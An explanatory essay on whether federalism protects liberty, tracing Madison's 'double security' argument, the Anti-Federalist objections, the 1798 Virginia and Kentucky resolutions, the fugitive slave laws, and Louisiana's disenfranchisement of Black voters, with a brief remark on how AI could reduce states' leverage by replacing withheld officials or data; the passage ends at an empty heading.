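# Whether Federalism Protects Liberty, and How Advanced AI Could Erode It

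## What federalism divides, and what liberty means in the argument

Federalism is a constitutional division of power between a national government and subnational governments, neither of which can abolish the other at will. The subnational governments are called states in the United States, India and Brazil, provinces in Canada, and cantons in Switzerland. Each makes the final decisions on some subjects, and its leaders answer to its own voters rather than to the national government. Since the eighteenth century, defenders of federalism have said that it protects liberty, and critics have answered that it often protects local majorities who want to oppress others. The two sides often argue about different things, because they define "liberty" differently and because some of them are defending local government in general, which a country can have without being a federation.

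### Federations, confederations and unitary states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) describes the usual features of a federation. A constitution divides power by territory, and neither the national government nor a member can change the division alone. Citizens elect both governments, and both act directly on them. The United States under its present Constitution is the standard example. *Federalism as an institutional doctrine* (Da Silva 2023) adds Canada, Australia and Germany.

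A confederation is looser than a federation. Its members can usually leave and can veto many common decisions. The common body gives orders to member governments rather than to individuals, and it often has no taxes of its own. The American states formed a confederation before the present Constitution took effect in 1789. *Why States Rather Than a Single Consolidated Nation* (McConnell, 2024) describes how the confederation's Congress depended on the states to enforce national decisions. The European Union is mostly confederal but has several features of a federation.

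In a unitary state, such as France, one central authority has all the final power, though the state may still have elected mayors and regional councils with large budgets. Having lower levels of government carry out public tasks is called decentralization, and a national government may be free to reverse it. Custom is a weak barrier to such a reversal. According to an encyclopedia entry from the Center for the Study of Federalism, England's strong traditions of local autonomy did not stop elected parliaments from taking power back when a national majority thought it necessary.

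Many familiar arguments for federalism are actually arguments for decentralization. McConnell gives an example with two states of 100 people each. In State A, 70 people want to ban sports betting, and in State B, 40 do. A single national vote produces a ban by 110 to 90, so 110 people get the law they want. If each state decides for itself, A bans betting and B allows it, so 130 people get the law they want, 70 in A and 60 in B. A unitary government could achieve the same gain by letting two provinces choose, but it could not assure them that they would still have the choice next year. The case for federalism itself therefore rests on conflicts in which a national government wants to take a power back and cannot.

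A written constitution does not guarantee this. The Soviet constitution gave every republic a right to secede, but for nearly all of the country's history no republic could have used it. The Center for the Study of Federalism therefore also requires that power actually lie with several governments that can largely sustain themselves.

### Three meanings of liberty

In one sense, liberty can mean an individual's rights against any government, such as the rights to speak, to worship, and to have a fair trial. National, state, and local governments can all violate these rights, and each can protect people from violations by another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records arguments for protection in both directions. A national government with authority to intervene can protect a minority from its own state, and a state with constitutional powers can shield people from the national government.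 Either arrangement helps only if the government doing the protecting is less likely to abuse people's rights than the one it protects them from.

Liberty may also mean a people's safety from a national tyranny. The danger is that one person or party captures the whole government at once, and the remedy is to leave some of its powers with others. A state need not be especially kind or well run to obstruct a would-be dictator. James Madison tied this kind of safety to individual rights with his claim of a "double security", that rights are safer when two levels of government check each other and each is also divided internally.

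Liberty may also mean a community's power to govern itself, as when a town sets its school hours, a state sets its criminal law, or a minority nation keeps its language in its own courts. This liberty belongs to a group, which exercises it mostly by majority vote. The betting example measures this kind of liberty and also shows its limit, because the 30 people in State A who wanted to bet lose when the state decides, just as they would have lost under a national decision. McConnell grants that the argument works only for questions that majorities ought to decide. Some protections, such as the ban on punishing an act that was legal when the person did it, bind both levels of American government, so federalism cannot give either level the power to override them.

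A measure can serve one of these liberties and harm another. In the first Congress, Madison proposed a constitutional amendment with the words "No State shall violate the equal right of conscience". He called it, together with similar guarantees of speech, the press and jury trial, the most valuable of his proposals. Six of the thirteen states then had an established religion of some sort. The amendment would have given dissenters in those states a right, but it would also have taken a power of self-government from the majority. The Senate rejected it, and the Bill of Rights restrained only the national government, which could neither set up a church nor interfere with the states' churches.

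McConnell thinks the outcome understandable. A national church would have been harder to escape and harder to disestablish, dissenters moved to more tolerant states, and the last state establishment was gone by 1834. This is a fair defense of the choice as a protection against national tyranny, but it is weaker from the point of view of a dissenter who didn't move and had no national remedy for more than forty years. Two people could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether federalism had protected liberty.

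### What a national government needs from the others

Whichever liberty is at stake, a subnational government can protect it from the national government only if it has some way to resist. It can resist partly through the courts and otherwise through leverage, meaning the ability to make a national policy fail, slow down or cost more by withholding something the national government needs.

The most obvious thing states and cities can withhold is the work of their officials. They employ police officers, clerks, inspectors and caseworkers, and a national program that relies on these workers will stall if they do not take part. States that do take part also have leverage. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken point out in *Uncooperative Federalism* that a state that carries out national policy can use that role to dissent from it.

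Besides ordinary staff, American states have armed police and the National Guard, a part-time military force that each governor commands until the president takes it into national service.

Either the states or the national government can gain power over the other by withholding money. A confederation without its own taxes depends on funds that its members can refuse to provide. The modern American government collects its own taxes and gives large sums to the states, so the threat to withhold money now comes mostly from Washington. A post on the law blog Balkinization (2026) argues that President Donald Trump has taken much of Congress's control over spending and that this is seriously undermining federalism. It disagrees with scholars who expect states run by the party out of power to provide an effective opposition.

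Information includes criminal records, driver's licenses, benefit files and voter rolls. States and cities gather much of it for their own work, and national agencies want it for purposes the states may oppose.

Running elections gives subnational governments some control over how the national government establishes its claim to office. If states print and count the ballots, a president who wants to change the rules has to persuade, sue or bypass many people who do not work for the president.

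The American Constitution requires the states' consent for some changes. An amendment needs the approval of three-fourths of the states, or 38 of the 50, so any 13 can block it. Congress also cannot shrink a state or merge it with another without that state's consent.

Citizens can also move to another state, which is easier than emigrating. Because they take their taxes and skills with them, leaving puts pressure on the government they left. It also gives them some protection, even if that government never changes. Both effects last only while the states' laws differ.

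The history of federalism since 1787 is largely a history of how governments and citizens have used and lost these kinds of leverage. None of them is good in itself, because the same refusal can protect either a persecuted person or a persecutor.

### Three American rules

Much of that record is American, and a few rules of American law govern it. (Americans call the national government "the federal government", and a federal judge is a judge of the national courts.)

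National law overrides conflicting state law, an effect lawyers call preemption. Only national laws that the Constitution permits have this effect, and the Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and reserves the rest to the states or the people.

The national government may not order state officials to carry out its programs. The leading case is *Printz v. United States* (1997). In 1993 Congress passed the Brady Act, which required the chief law enforcement officer of each locality to make a reasonable effort, within five business days, to find out whether a handgun buyer could lawfully have the gun. Two sheriffs, Jay Printz of Montana and Richard Mack of Arizona, sued. The national government replied that it was asking for limited help and leaving no policy for the sheriffs to make. The Supreme Court sided with the sheriffs, five to four. The majority quoted Madison on the double security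 and reasoned that the national government's power would grow "immeasurably" if it could press the police of fifty states into service at no cost to itself. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, pointed to the benefits that other countries and the European Union see in federal systems of a different kind. The majority thought such comparisons were useful for writing a constitution but inappropriate for interpreting one.

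The rule against commandeering has exceptions. State judges must apply national law. States may volunteer to help carry it out, and Congress may pay them to, although the Court has limited financial coercion. The Printz majority did not decide whether the rule covers laws that only require states to hand over information.

Lower courts were still applying the rule in 2026. *Trump Loses Another Sanctuary City Case* (Somin 2026) describes a ruling of October 15 that upheld New York City's limits on how far its employees may help national immigration officers or share information with them. The government said it only wanted to remove obstacles. Judge Reyes called its argument a "backdoor" around the Constitution, since a city that cannot forbid its employees to help has lost control of their time. The judge had already ruled for the city on other grounds, so the decision did not depend on this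 point, but Somin says numerous other courts have ruled the same way. The ruling treats information much like labor, which goes further than the Supreme Court did in 1997.

States run elections, including those for national office. Congress may override their rules for congressional elections, but the Constitution gives the president no specific power over elections. According to Roll Call's *Judge blocks Trump order to restrict mail voting* (2026), a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the order on that basis in June 2026. *Courts have protected states' rights to manage elections, despite Trump's efforts* (Lopez and Keith, 2026) found that federal courts had mostly widened the president's authority during this period, with elections the exception.

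Even with this kind of legal protection, the national government can pressure states in other ways. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Chen on Anti-Coercion Beyond the Spending Clause*, 2026), legal scholar David Chen lists recent examples, including criminal investigations of local officials who refuse to help with immigration enforcement and a refusal to deliver ballots in states that will not hand over voter data. These methods still aim to make states cooperate, and a government that no longer wanted their cooperation would be harder to resist. *Commandeering, Coercion, and Executive Power* (Bulman-Pozen, 2026) identifies this as the new difficulty, since the Constitution protects states against commandeering and coercion, but they now face a national government that sidelines them completely.

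Something similar happened after the sheriffs' own case. The Brady Act required them to check buyers only until a national computer system was ready to do so instantly. The GAO's *Gun Control* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, dates the start of that system, which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) manages, to November 30, 1998, seventeen months after the sheriffs won. From then on the federal government did not need the sheriffs to run the checks, but it still needed the states' files, so the states' leverage now came from their information instead of their officers. The Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2019) describes a system that searches state and local records along with national ones, and some states carry out the checks themselves.

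Advanced AI raises the same question, across many more kinds of work, of what happens to a state's leverage when the national government can get elsewhere what the state withholds. If software can do the work of the missing officials, or infer from other data what a state's files would have shown, the state's refusal might no longer change the result, even if the state keeps every legal right to refuse.

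## Madison's argument for two governments, 1787 to 1800

The belief that a national government will hesitate to fight states it depends on is as old as the Constitution. The Philadelphia convention finished drafting the Constitution on September 17, 1787, and each state then had to decide whether to ratify it. Opponents, who became known as Anti-Federalists, warned that the new government would absorb the states. A pamphleteer using the name Federal Farmer complained in *Letters to the Republican* (1787) that Americans had set out to repair their federal system, but that this plan would in time end their condition as "thirteen republics, under a federal head". James Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay replied in New York newspapers with the essays now called *The Federalist*, which they signed Publius.

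### The double security

Madison stated the central claim in *The Federalist 51* (1788). (Hamilton also said he wrote the essay, but its modern editors think Madison wrote it.) In a single republic, the people hand all their power to one government, and only its division into legislature, executive and courts guards against abuse. The American plan kept that division within each government and also divided power between the state and federal governments, so that, in Madison's words, "a double security arises to the rights of the people."

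Madison relied on officials' self-interest, rather than their virtue, to maintain these divisions. They would defend the powers of their own offices because they had a personal stake in them, so that "ambition" would "counteract ambition". But this passage is about the branches of one government. Madison also asserted in the essay that the two governments would restrain each other, but he barely explained how.

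Hamilton had offered an explanation six weeks earlier, in *The Federalist 28* (1787). He argued that if the rulers of a country with only one government seize powers they have no right to, citizens must take up arms "without concert, without system", because their districts have no governments of their own, and the rulers can crush them early. A state legislature is much better placed to resist because it can see the danger sooner than ordinary people can, already has officials, resources and public trust, and can write to other legislatures and combine forces with them. The national government would be just as ready to check the rulers of a state. If either government invaded the people's rights, the people could use the other against it, and whichever one they backed would win.

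Hamilton thought that the size of the country would help too. An army that had subdued one state would have to leave to fight in the next, and resistance would then revive in the first. He called it an axiom that the states would provide "complete security" against national attacks on liberty "in all possible contingencies". This very strong claim depends on the states being both willing and able to resist.

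### Why Madison expected the states to win

Madison argued for both points in *The Federalist 45* and *The Federalist 46*, published three days apart in 1788. His case has three premises: people are more attached to their states than to the Union, the national government needs the states' officers, and the states have armed men on their side.

Madison gave practical reasons for people's attachment to their states. States would have more jobs to give out, would regulate the matters closest to people's daily lives, and would employ people whom the voters knew personally. He also cited the war against Britain, when Congress was as active and important as it was ever likely to be and was pursuing what nearly everyone wanted. Once the first enthusiasm had passed, people still turned back to their state governments. Madison expected members of Congress to favor their states too, just as state legislators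 tended to put their counties ahead of the state.

Madison supported the premise about officers with a rough count. He listed the states' legislators, judges, justices of the peace, militia officers, and county and town officials, who together served "three millions and more of people". In any district with one national tax collector, he expected at least thirty or forty state and local officers, many of them locally influential. He gave no national total, and he was estimating the size of a government that did not exist yet.

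He also predicted that the national government would use these people. State officers would generally collect its internal taxes, under rules made by the states, and state judges would probably exercise some of its judicial power. If he was right, a national government that quarreled with the states would risk a quarrel with much of its own workforce. It would also owe its existence partly to the states, since their legislatures were to elect the Senate and had to take part in choosing the president.

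In *The Federalist 46* Madison described how a state could resist an unpopular national measure without using force. Its people might refuse to cooperate with national officers, its governor would show disapproval, and its legislature would create legal obstacles. In a large state this would be a serious impediment, and if several neighboring states agreed, the national government "would hardly be willing to encounter" the obstruction. A state could carry out its own popular measures more easily, because its officers were on the spot and could act immediately.

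Madison argued that only a general attack on the states' authority would lead to armed conflict. For the sake of argument, he granted his opponents their worst case, a standing army as large as the country could support and entirely devoted to the national government. He wrote that, according to "the best computation", no country could keep more than one hundredth of its population under arms. For a population of three million, that is 30,000, and Madison put the army at 25,000 to 30,000 at most. He argued that a militia of nearly half a million would oppose it, outnumbering it by between 17 and 20 to one.

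Madison relied on organization as well as numbers. He thought Europeans might be able to overthrow their kings with weapons alone, and he was certain they would if they also had local governments to organize them and officers appointed by those governments. His calculation depends little on the size of the country, since a larger population supports both a larger army and a larger militia. But it assumes that the militia will follow the states and that one professional soldier is not worth twenty part-time ones.

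Madison ended with an argument that he considered conclusive. If the national government depended on the people, it would not adopt schemes they hated. If it did not depend on them, they would side with the states and defeat it. The argument omits the case of a government that oppresses a minority with the approval of most voters. Such a government depends on the people and keeps the majority's confidence, so neither restraint would stop it. Madison knew this problem well, but he thought it arose mainly in the states.

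### The danger from local majorities

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a minority or a majority, united by a passion or interest "adverse to the rights of other citizens" or to the good of the whole community. Voters can defeat a minority faction at the polls, but a majority faction can use the government against everyone else. Madison thought this was more likely in a small society, which has fewer interests, so one of them more often holds a majority, and its members can more easily find each other and act together. If you "extend the sphere," he wrote, a majority is less likely to share a motive to invade other people's rights. He argued that a leader might stir up unrest in one state but could not spread it through the rest. His examples were religious persecution, paper money, the cancellation of debts and the equal division of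 property.

It follows that people's rights are safer with the Union than with the states, which weakens the case for relying on the states to guard liberty. *The Federalist 51* makes both arguments. Shortly after describing the double security, it warns that dividing the Union into smaller units would make oppression by majorities easier, and predicts that Rhode Island, left to itself, would soon show how insecure rights were there.

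Madison could hold both views because he was describing two dangers. Rulers may oppress the people, and one part of the people may oppress another. He related both dangers to the size of a republic in a letter of October 24, 1787, printed in *The Founders' Constitution* as *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. A majority combines too easily against the weaker party if the republic is too small, and citizens find it too hard to organize a defense against their rulers if it is too large. He therefore wanted a republic "of a mean extent". State governments make defense against rulers easier in a large country because they give citizens an existing organization. At the end of *The Federalist 51* he wrote that a suitable mixture of "the federal principle" would let a republic grow very large.

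Modern evidence gives the fear of local majorities some support. McConnell cites research finding that like-minded groups adopt more extreme policies than their members favored beforehand, with the best evidence coming from three-judge panels. Panels drawn from one party reach more extreme results, and a single judge from the other party moderates them. A three-judge panel is very different from a state legislature, though. McConnell also notes that Madison underestimated small, intensely interested groups, which can win even when heavily outnumbered. McConnell is less sure Madison was right that self-interested rulers are easier to control in the states, since single parties have run most big cities for decades.

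Madison did not think the Constitution had solved the problem. He had wanted Congress to have a veto over state laws, both to defend national authority and to protect individuals from their own states. The convention rejected it "by a bare majority", he told Jefferson. He doubted that courts could replace the veto, because preventing a bad law was easier than striking it down later, an injured person might be unable to afford a case against a state, and a state that broke national law might not obey a judge. A year later, in a letter excerpted in Liberty Fund's *Madison on "Parchment Barriers" and the defence of liberty II (1788)*, he complained that "overbearing majorities in every State" had repeatedly violated bills of rights. The double security that Americans adopted was therefore weaker in one direction than Madison wanted. The states had many ways to obstruct the national government,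 but it had few ways to stop a state from mistreating its own people.

The letter to Jefferson is also evidence against the suspicion that Madison exaggerated the strength of the states in the *Federalist* essays to calm voters. He told Jefferson privately that the states were much more likely to encroach on the national government than the reverse. He regretted this prospect and gave it as a reason for the veto he had failed to win.

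### The Anti-Federalist objection

The best statement of the case against Madison came before he had published any of these essays. *Brutus I* (1787), by a New York writer using that name, begins with the powers the national government would have. It could tax without a fixed limit, raise armies, organize and arm the militia, set up its own courts, and pass any law "necessary and proper" to these ends. National law would override state law. Brutus imagined Congress repealing a state's tax because it interfered with the collection of a national one, which would leave the state with no means of support. He argued that Congress could use such broad powers to eliminate the state governments, whether or not the Constitution permitted this particular law, and that "if they may do it, it is pretty certain they will".

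Brutus thought national officials would always have a reason to get rid of the states, because people with power try to get more of it and the states would be "a clog upon the wheels" of the national government. Madison agreed that the states could obstruct the national government, but he thought this ability would protect them.

Madison's reply in *The Federalist 46* does not fully answer Brutus's argument. Madison ridiculed the idea that voters would elect an unbroken series of traitors who steadily built up an army while the states looked on and kept supplying it. But Brutus's argument requires only ordinary officials who want their programs to work. They could remove one obstacle at a time, and any single step would not necessarily be alarming enough to unite thirteen states.

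Brutus also attacked the premise about officers. He observed in *Brutus 1*, as reprinted by Hillsdale College, that the Constitution required no "intervention of the state governments" to carry out any national power. Madison could hardly deny this, because he had made a similar point in his letter to Jefferson. He wrote that a government which acts on states must depend on voluntary obedience or on something like civil war, and that the convention had therefore designed one to operate on individuals "without their intervention". The expectation that the national government would rely on state officers was thus only a forecast of how it would choose to work. Hamilton had already predicted otherwise for internal taxes in *The Federalist 30*, according to an editors' note to *The Federalist 45*.

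### The first test, 1798 to 1800

About ten years after ratification, Congress passed the Sedition Act, which Madison considered a plain invasion of liberty. The act, signed by President John Adams in 1798, made it a crime to publish "false, scandalous, or malicious writing" against the government. According to Middle Tennessee State University's account, its supporters argued that it widened freedom of the press because defendants could escape punishment by proving their statements true. The accompanying Alien Acts gave the president broad power over immigrants.

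Madison and Jefferson, then vice president, secretly wrote protests for two state legislatures to adopt. Virginia's protest declared that when the national government made a "deliberate, palpable, and dangerous" use of powers it did not have, the states had a right and a duty "to interpose". It called on the other states to agree and to take "necessary and proper measures". Jefferson's draft for Kentucky went further and claimed that a state could "nullify" an unconstitutional national law. The introduction to *The Kentucky Resolutions, 1799* explains that the legislature omitted that claim in November 1798 but added it a year later.

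*The Federalist 46* had predicted that an attack on the states' authority would cause "general alarm" and that every state government would "espouse the common cause", but this did not happen. According to Teaching American History's *Response to the Virginia Resolutions*, several legislatures did not reply and several strongly disagreed. Tennessee and Georgia opposed the Acts but did not endorse interposition. Massachusetts answered that judging national laws was a job for the national courts, and that state legislatures could only propose amendments. In an address excerpted in University of Chicago Press' *Amendment I (Speech and Press)*, a minority of Virginia's own legislators defended the Sedition Act, arguing that constant slander of the government leads to revolt.

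These were the views of legislatures. The historian Frank Anderson, in *Contemporary Opinion of the Virginia and Kentucky Resolutions* (1899), complained that earlier writers had relied on seven states' official answers and knew very little about what the public thought. Still, the official answers matter most for Madison's theory, because he had expected legislatures to organize the resistance. He had not allowed for legislatures that approved of the national government's actions.

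Madison answered the critics in January 1800, in a report excerpted as *Report on the Virginia Resolutions*. He maintained that the states could judge a violation of the Constitution in the last resort, but only in extreme cases, and by "states" he meant the people of each state acting in their highest capacity. He claimed much less for a legislature's protest. Such declarations were "expressions of opinion", he wrote in the full text adopted by the Virginia House of Delegates, whereas courts' rulings took effect "by force". A legislature could also petition Congress, ask its senators to propose an amendment, or join other states in applying for a convention. Madison even boasted that Virginia had upheld the Union's laws without internal resistance. He reminded readers that the Constitution's supporters had promised in 1788 that the states would watch for usurpation and "sound the alarm",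 and said Virginia had done exactly this.

The report also explained why an alarm was needed. Officials in power could use the Sedition Act to punish their critics, but their challengers could not, so voters could not examine the candidates equally. The law thus weakened the national government's dependence on the people, which Madison had counted on to restrain it. A state legislature was a useful critic because it could publish arguments that might have put a newspaper editor on trial.

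The protest did not suspend the law for anyone. The law ended because Jefferson's party won the election of 1800 and let the Acts expire. Madison's report circulated widely during the campaign, according to the introduction to *Virginia Report of 1799*. The National Constitution Center credits the resolutions with helping Jefferson win, though they were one influence among many and nobody can say how many votes they changed. State protest worked by persuading voters across the country, and it would have failed if they had been content with the Act or if the government had been able to control the election.

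The result was also a narrower victory for free speech than it looks. *The Sedition Act*, a history of the law, recounts that many of Jefferson's supporters in the states went on to prosecute their own critics, often with his permission. Madison's theory allowed this, since he held that the power to punish seditious speech belonged to the states.

The contest of force that Madison had calculated never took place in these years. The closest event was the 1794 tax revolt in western Pennsylvania, when militia from neighboring states turned out for the national government. Hamilton had expected this when a rising was confined to part of one state, but it showed that the half a million militiamen would not automatically side with the states.

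### Which premises belonged to 1788

Some of Madison's argument rests on rules that are still in the Constitution. The national government does not appoint the state governments, and they can investigate, publish, tax and coordinate with each other. Virginia used these abilities in 1798, and they did not depend on the size of any army.

McConnell judges that people were far more attached to their states in 1787 than they are now. Madison foresaw that this attachment might weaken, and wrote in *The Federalist 46* that people could come to prefer the national government if it gave "manifest and irresistible proofs of a better administration". He saw no reason to prevent this, because he valued the states only as a means to the people's happiness.

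The military balance depended on what a poor country could afford and on the weapons of the period. Hamilton wrote only that a large army would be impossible "for a long time to come", and that the population would grow along with the means of paying for one. His argument addresses the number of soldiers but not their equipment, and Congress later changed who controls the militia. State legislatures also lost their power to choose senators in 1913, when the Seventeenth Amendment gave it to voters.

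The states' advantage in officials has lasted longer, but the Constitution never guaranteed it. Madison assumed that the national government would have few employees and would find it convenient to use state officials. Nothing in the Constitution prevented it from hiring more people or finding another way to get the work done.

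## American states as oppressors and as refuges, from slavery to segregation

Congress first seriously tried to do without state officials in 1850, when it passed the Fugitive Slave Act to return escaped people to slavery. Slaveholders asked for the law, and northern states resisted it. This reverses the familiar picture of American federalism, in which southern states claim their rights and the national government defends the oppressed. That picture fits the period after 1890 better, when southern states disenfranchised nearly all their Black voters, although the national government did little to defend them for decades.

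### Slavery as state law

The original Constitution never used the word "slave", as the historian Matthew Pinsker points out in *After 1850* (2018). State laws made people slaves, giving children born to enslaved mothers the same status. They also denied legal force to enslaved people's marriages, barred enslaved people from testifying against white people, and set up patrols that could stop and whip anyone found away from home without a pass. Most northern and southern politicians agreed that Congress could not abolish slavery in a state that wanted to keep it. By 1860, nearly four million people were enslaved in fifteen states.

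Other states used the same authority to end slavery. Pennsylvania began gradual abolition in 1780, and in 1788 it set a £100 penalty for forcibly taking free Black people out of the state to sell them. Freedom in the North was often limited. Illinois and Iowa tried to stop free Black people from moving in, though the Illinois laws also punished anyone who tried to kidnap a free Black resident.

A free state could shelter people who had escaped slavery only if they could stay there. The Constitution barred state laws from freeing people who had escaped slavery in another state and required that they "be delivered up" when their owners claimed them, but it did not specify who had to deliver them. Pinsker recounts that two South Carolina delegates had wanted states to hand over fugitives as they did criminals. Northern delegates objected to the expense, and Roger Sherman of Connecticut saw no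 more reason for the public to seize a slave than a horse.

### The fugitive slave laws

Congress filled part of the gap with the *Fugitive Slave Act of 1793*. It let an owner or agent seize a person, bring the captive before a national judge or any county, city or town magistrate, and obtain a certificate of removal by offering satisfactory proof. A state often had only one or two national courts, according to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*. The system therefore needed local magistrates, as Madison had expected national programs generally would.

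*Prigg v. Pennsylvania* arose from the capture of Margaret Morgan, who had moved from Maryland to Pennsylvania in 1832 with her husband, a free Black man. There was evidence that her owner had freed her (Mosvick, 2020, *On this day, the Supreme Court decides Prigg v. Pennsylvania*), but the heir to the estate sent Edward Prigg and others to capture her. A constable brought her before a Pennsylvania magistrate, who refused to take the case. Prigg took her and her children to Maryland anyway, including a child born in Pennsylvania more than a year after her arrival, and delivered them to the claimant, Margaret Ashmore. A slave trader later bought them. Pennsylvania convicted Prigg of kidnapping under an 1826 law that carried seven to twenty-one years of hard labor.

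In *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842) the Supreme Court reversed Prigg's conviction. It held that an owner could recapture a fugitive slave in any state if he did so without a breach of the peace, and that no state could restrict or delay this right. But the Court reasoned that returning fugitives was a national duty, which the states had no obligation to carry out. State magistrates could hear cases if they chose, unless their state forbade it. This was an early form of the rule against commandeering that two sheriffs relied on in *Printz* 155 years later.

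Northern legislatures acted on that suggestion. In March 1843 Massachusetts passed *An Act Further to Protect Personal Liberty*, which barred state judges from hearing claims under the 1793 Act and state officers from arresting or holding anyone as a fugitive slave. It also closed state and local jails to slave catchers. An officer who disobeyed risked a $1,000 fine or a year in jail. Massachusetts withdrew its labor and buildings, much as New York City did in the immigration dispute of 2026, but it did not claim that the national law was void.

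Congress answered with the *Fugitive Slave Act* of 1850, which shifted the work from state officials to commissioners, part-time officers of the national courts who had mostly handled bail, affidavits and minor federal cases. Commissioners could now issue warrants, appoint people to make arrests, summon bystanders to help, and send a person into slavery by granting a certificate of removal after a brief hearing. The accused could not testify, and no state court could interfere with the certificate. A commissioner earned ten dollars for granting a certificate and five for refusing one. Anyone who hid a fugitive risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine, plus $1,000 in damages. A national marshal whose prisoner escaped could owe the claimant the person's full value.

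The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 worked poorly because its officers lived among the people who opposed it. *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860* (Wingert, 2023) describes a national government of 26,274 civilian employees, about three-quarters of them in the postal service. Senator James Mason of Virginia had wanted one to three commissioners in every northern county, but only about forty handled any fugitive cases that decade. A commissioner in Detroit turned a Tennessee slaveholder away, explaining that issuing a warrant would lose him money and damage his reputation. Another, in Columbus, Ohio, told two Kentuckians to seize the runaways themselves, then locked his office and rode out of town.

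States could also put people who enforced the Act at legal risk. Pennsylvania officials repeatedly arrested three deputy marshals over an attempted capture, and an Indiana commissioner spent a large sum fighting a kidnapping indictment before prosecutors dropped it. Black residents organized vigilance committees, which watched the courthouses and sent for lawyers when a hearing began. About two-thirds of the people accused of escaping slavery had a lawyer, although the Act did not provide for one. The resulting delays were expensive for slaveholders. One in Virginia spent $1,450 to recover two people and then sold them for $1,500.

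Wingert counted 135 people whom national authorities captured under the Act between 1850 and 1860, of whom 107 were returned to slavery. Once a hearing began, the accused usually lost. But an estimated 1,000 to 3,000 people escaped each year. Even at the lower figure, authorities returned only about one person for every hundred who escaped, although slave catchers took others without any hearing. Pinsker estimates that a fugitive who crossed into the North was at least ten times likelier to succeed than to fail. His estimate relies partly on the records of committees that helped fugitives, which would miss many failures, but a great many captures would have to be missing before failure became the likelier outcome.

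The Act still did great harm where its officers were determined. Four commissioners accounted for half of all returns, and Cincinnati had 60 percent of the returns between 1855 and 1860. In 1856 Margaret Garner, captured there after fleeing Kentucky, killed her daughter rather than see her returned to slavery.

### Wisconsin's defiance and the end of slavery

Wisconsin went beyond withholding help. In 1854 a crowd in Milwaukee broke into a jail and freed Joshua Glover, whom federal officers had arrested as a fugitive. Glover reached Canada, and the officers arrested Sherman Booth, a newspaper editor, for helping him escape. As the Federal Judicial Center's *Ableman v. Booth (1859)* recounts, Wisconsin's supreme court declared the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 unconstitutional and ordered Booth's release. After a federal court convicted Booth, the state court ordered his release again and refused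 to send its record to the U.S. Supreme Court.

The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Wisconsin in March 1859. Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that a state court could not free a prisoner held under national authority, because national law would otherwise mean different things in different states. Twelve days later, Wisconsin's legislature replied with a *Joint Resolution Relative to the Decision of the United States Supreme Court*. It called the ruling "void, and of no force" and, borrowing from the Virginia and Kentucky protests of 1798, urged "positive defiance". The state's defiance soon weakened, and its judges split evenly on Booth's next request. Booth served his thirty-day sentence but stayed in custody because he refused to pay his fine. Armed men broke him out, national officers recaptured him, and President James Buchanan eventually pardoned him.

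Massachusetts's method survived in law because the Supreme Court had already conceded in *Prigg* that it could not make a state judge hear a slaveholder's claim. Wisconsin's did not survive because it relied on a state judge's order, which the Court could reverse.

The resistance also helped bring on the Civil War. In its declaration of December 1860, South Carolina justified secession by complaining that fourteen states had refused for years to meet their constitutional obligations. It listed laws that made national statutes useless and objected that New York's courts would not let a slaveholder pass through with a slave. It also condemned Abraham Lincoln's election and his hostility to slavery, so fugitives were only part of the dispute. Wingert argues that the fugitive cases convinced slaveholders that slavery could not be secure in a federal system that left room for local dissent.

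Slavery ended when Union armies defeated the seceding states and the Thirteenth Amendment (1865) prohibited it throughout the country. The Fourteenth Amendment (1868) then required states to give everyone the equal protection of the laws, and the Fifteenth (1870) forbade them to deny the vote because of race. Congress gained the power to enforce both. These amendments gave the national government some of the power over abusive states that Madison had sought unsuccessfully in 1787.

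### How southern states removed Black voters

The new amendments worked for a time. In 1867, under military rule, Louisiana had 84,527 registered Black voters and 45,189 white ones. After years of organized white violence, President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the troops protecting the state's Republican government in 1877. Black men still made up about half of the registered voters in 1888. Federal judge John Minor Wisdom told this history in *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), a ruling on the state's voting test.

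Mississippi's constitution of 1890 gave other southern states a model for disenfranchising Black voters without mentioning race. Men had to pay a poll tax before voting, which excluded the poor of both races. They also had to pass a literacy test, but an "understanding clause" let an illiterate man qualify by explaining a passage of the constitution to the registrar's satisfaction, so the registrar could pass white applicants and fail Black ones.

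Louisiana followed in 1898 with a new constitution that required voters to be able to read and write or to own property assessed at $300. It exempted men who could have voted at the start of 1867, and their sons and grandsons. No Black man in Louisiana could vote then, so this "grandfather clause" helped only white men. The convention's president asked delegates, "doesn't it stop the negro from voting", and said that was what they had come for.

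The registration figures in Wisdom's opinion show how completely it succeeded.

| Year | Black voters registered in Louisiana | Main change in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1897 | 130,344 | Before the new constitution |
| 1900 | 5,320 | Literacy and property tests from 1898 |
| 1910 | 730 | No major change |
| 1942 | 957 | Understanding clause from 1921; white primary |
| 1952 | 120,000 | White primary illegal from 1944 |
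| 1956 | 161,410 | Before most of the purges |

White registration also fell by nearly a quarter between 1897 and 1900.

The white primary made registration almost pointless for Black citizens. Democrats won nearly every southern election, so their primary usually decided who took office, and the party admitted only white voters. After the Supreme Court outlawed white primaries in 1944, Louisiana turned to the understanding clause, which it had adopted in 1921 but rarely used.

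In the 1950s, a Louisiana legislative committee set up to defend segregation gave registrars test cards, and private groups called Citizens' Councils challenged Black voters already on the rolls. One registrar testified that the committee's chairman had told her to use "those hard cards" on Black applicants. Another accepted "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH" as a white applicant's explanation of a clause on free speech. Wisdom's court found that Black registration in the 21 parishes (counties) known to use the test had fallen from 25,361 to 10,351.

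*Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) found that the Black registration rate fell by nearly 30 percentage points in Louisiana parishes that used the understanding clause, a test for voter registration, with little effect on white registration. Some of this fall probably came from the purges that accompanied the test. The test and the purges both depended on local officials with wide discretion, the kind of officials Madison had counted on to protect people from national power.

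### Why Congress and the courts allowed it

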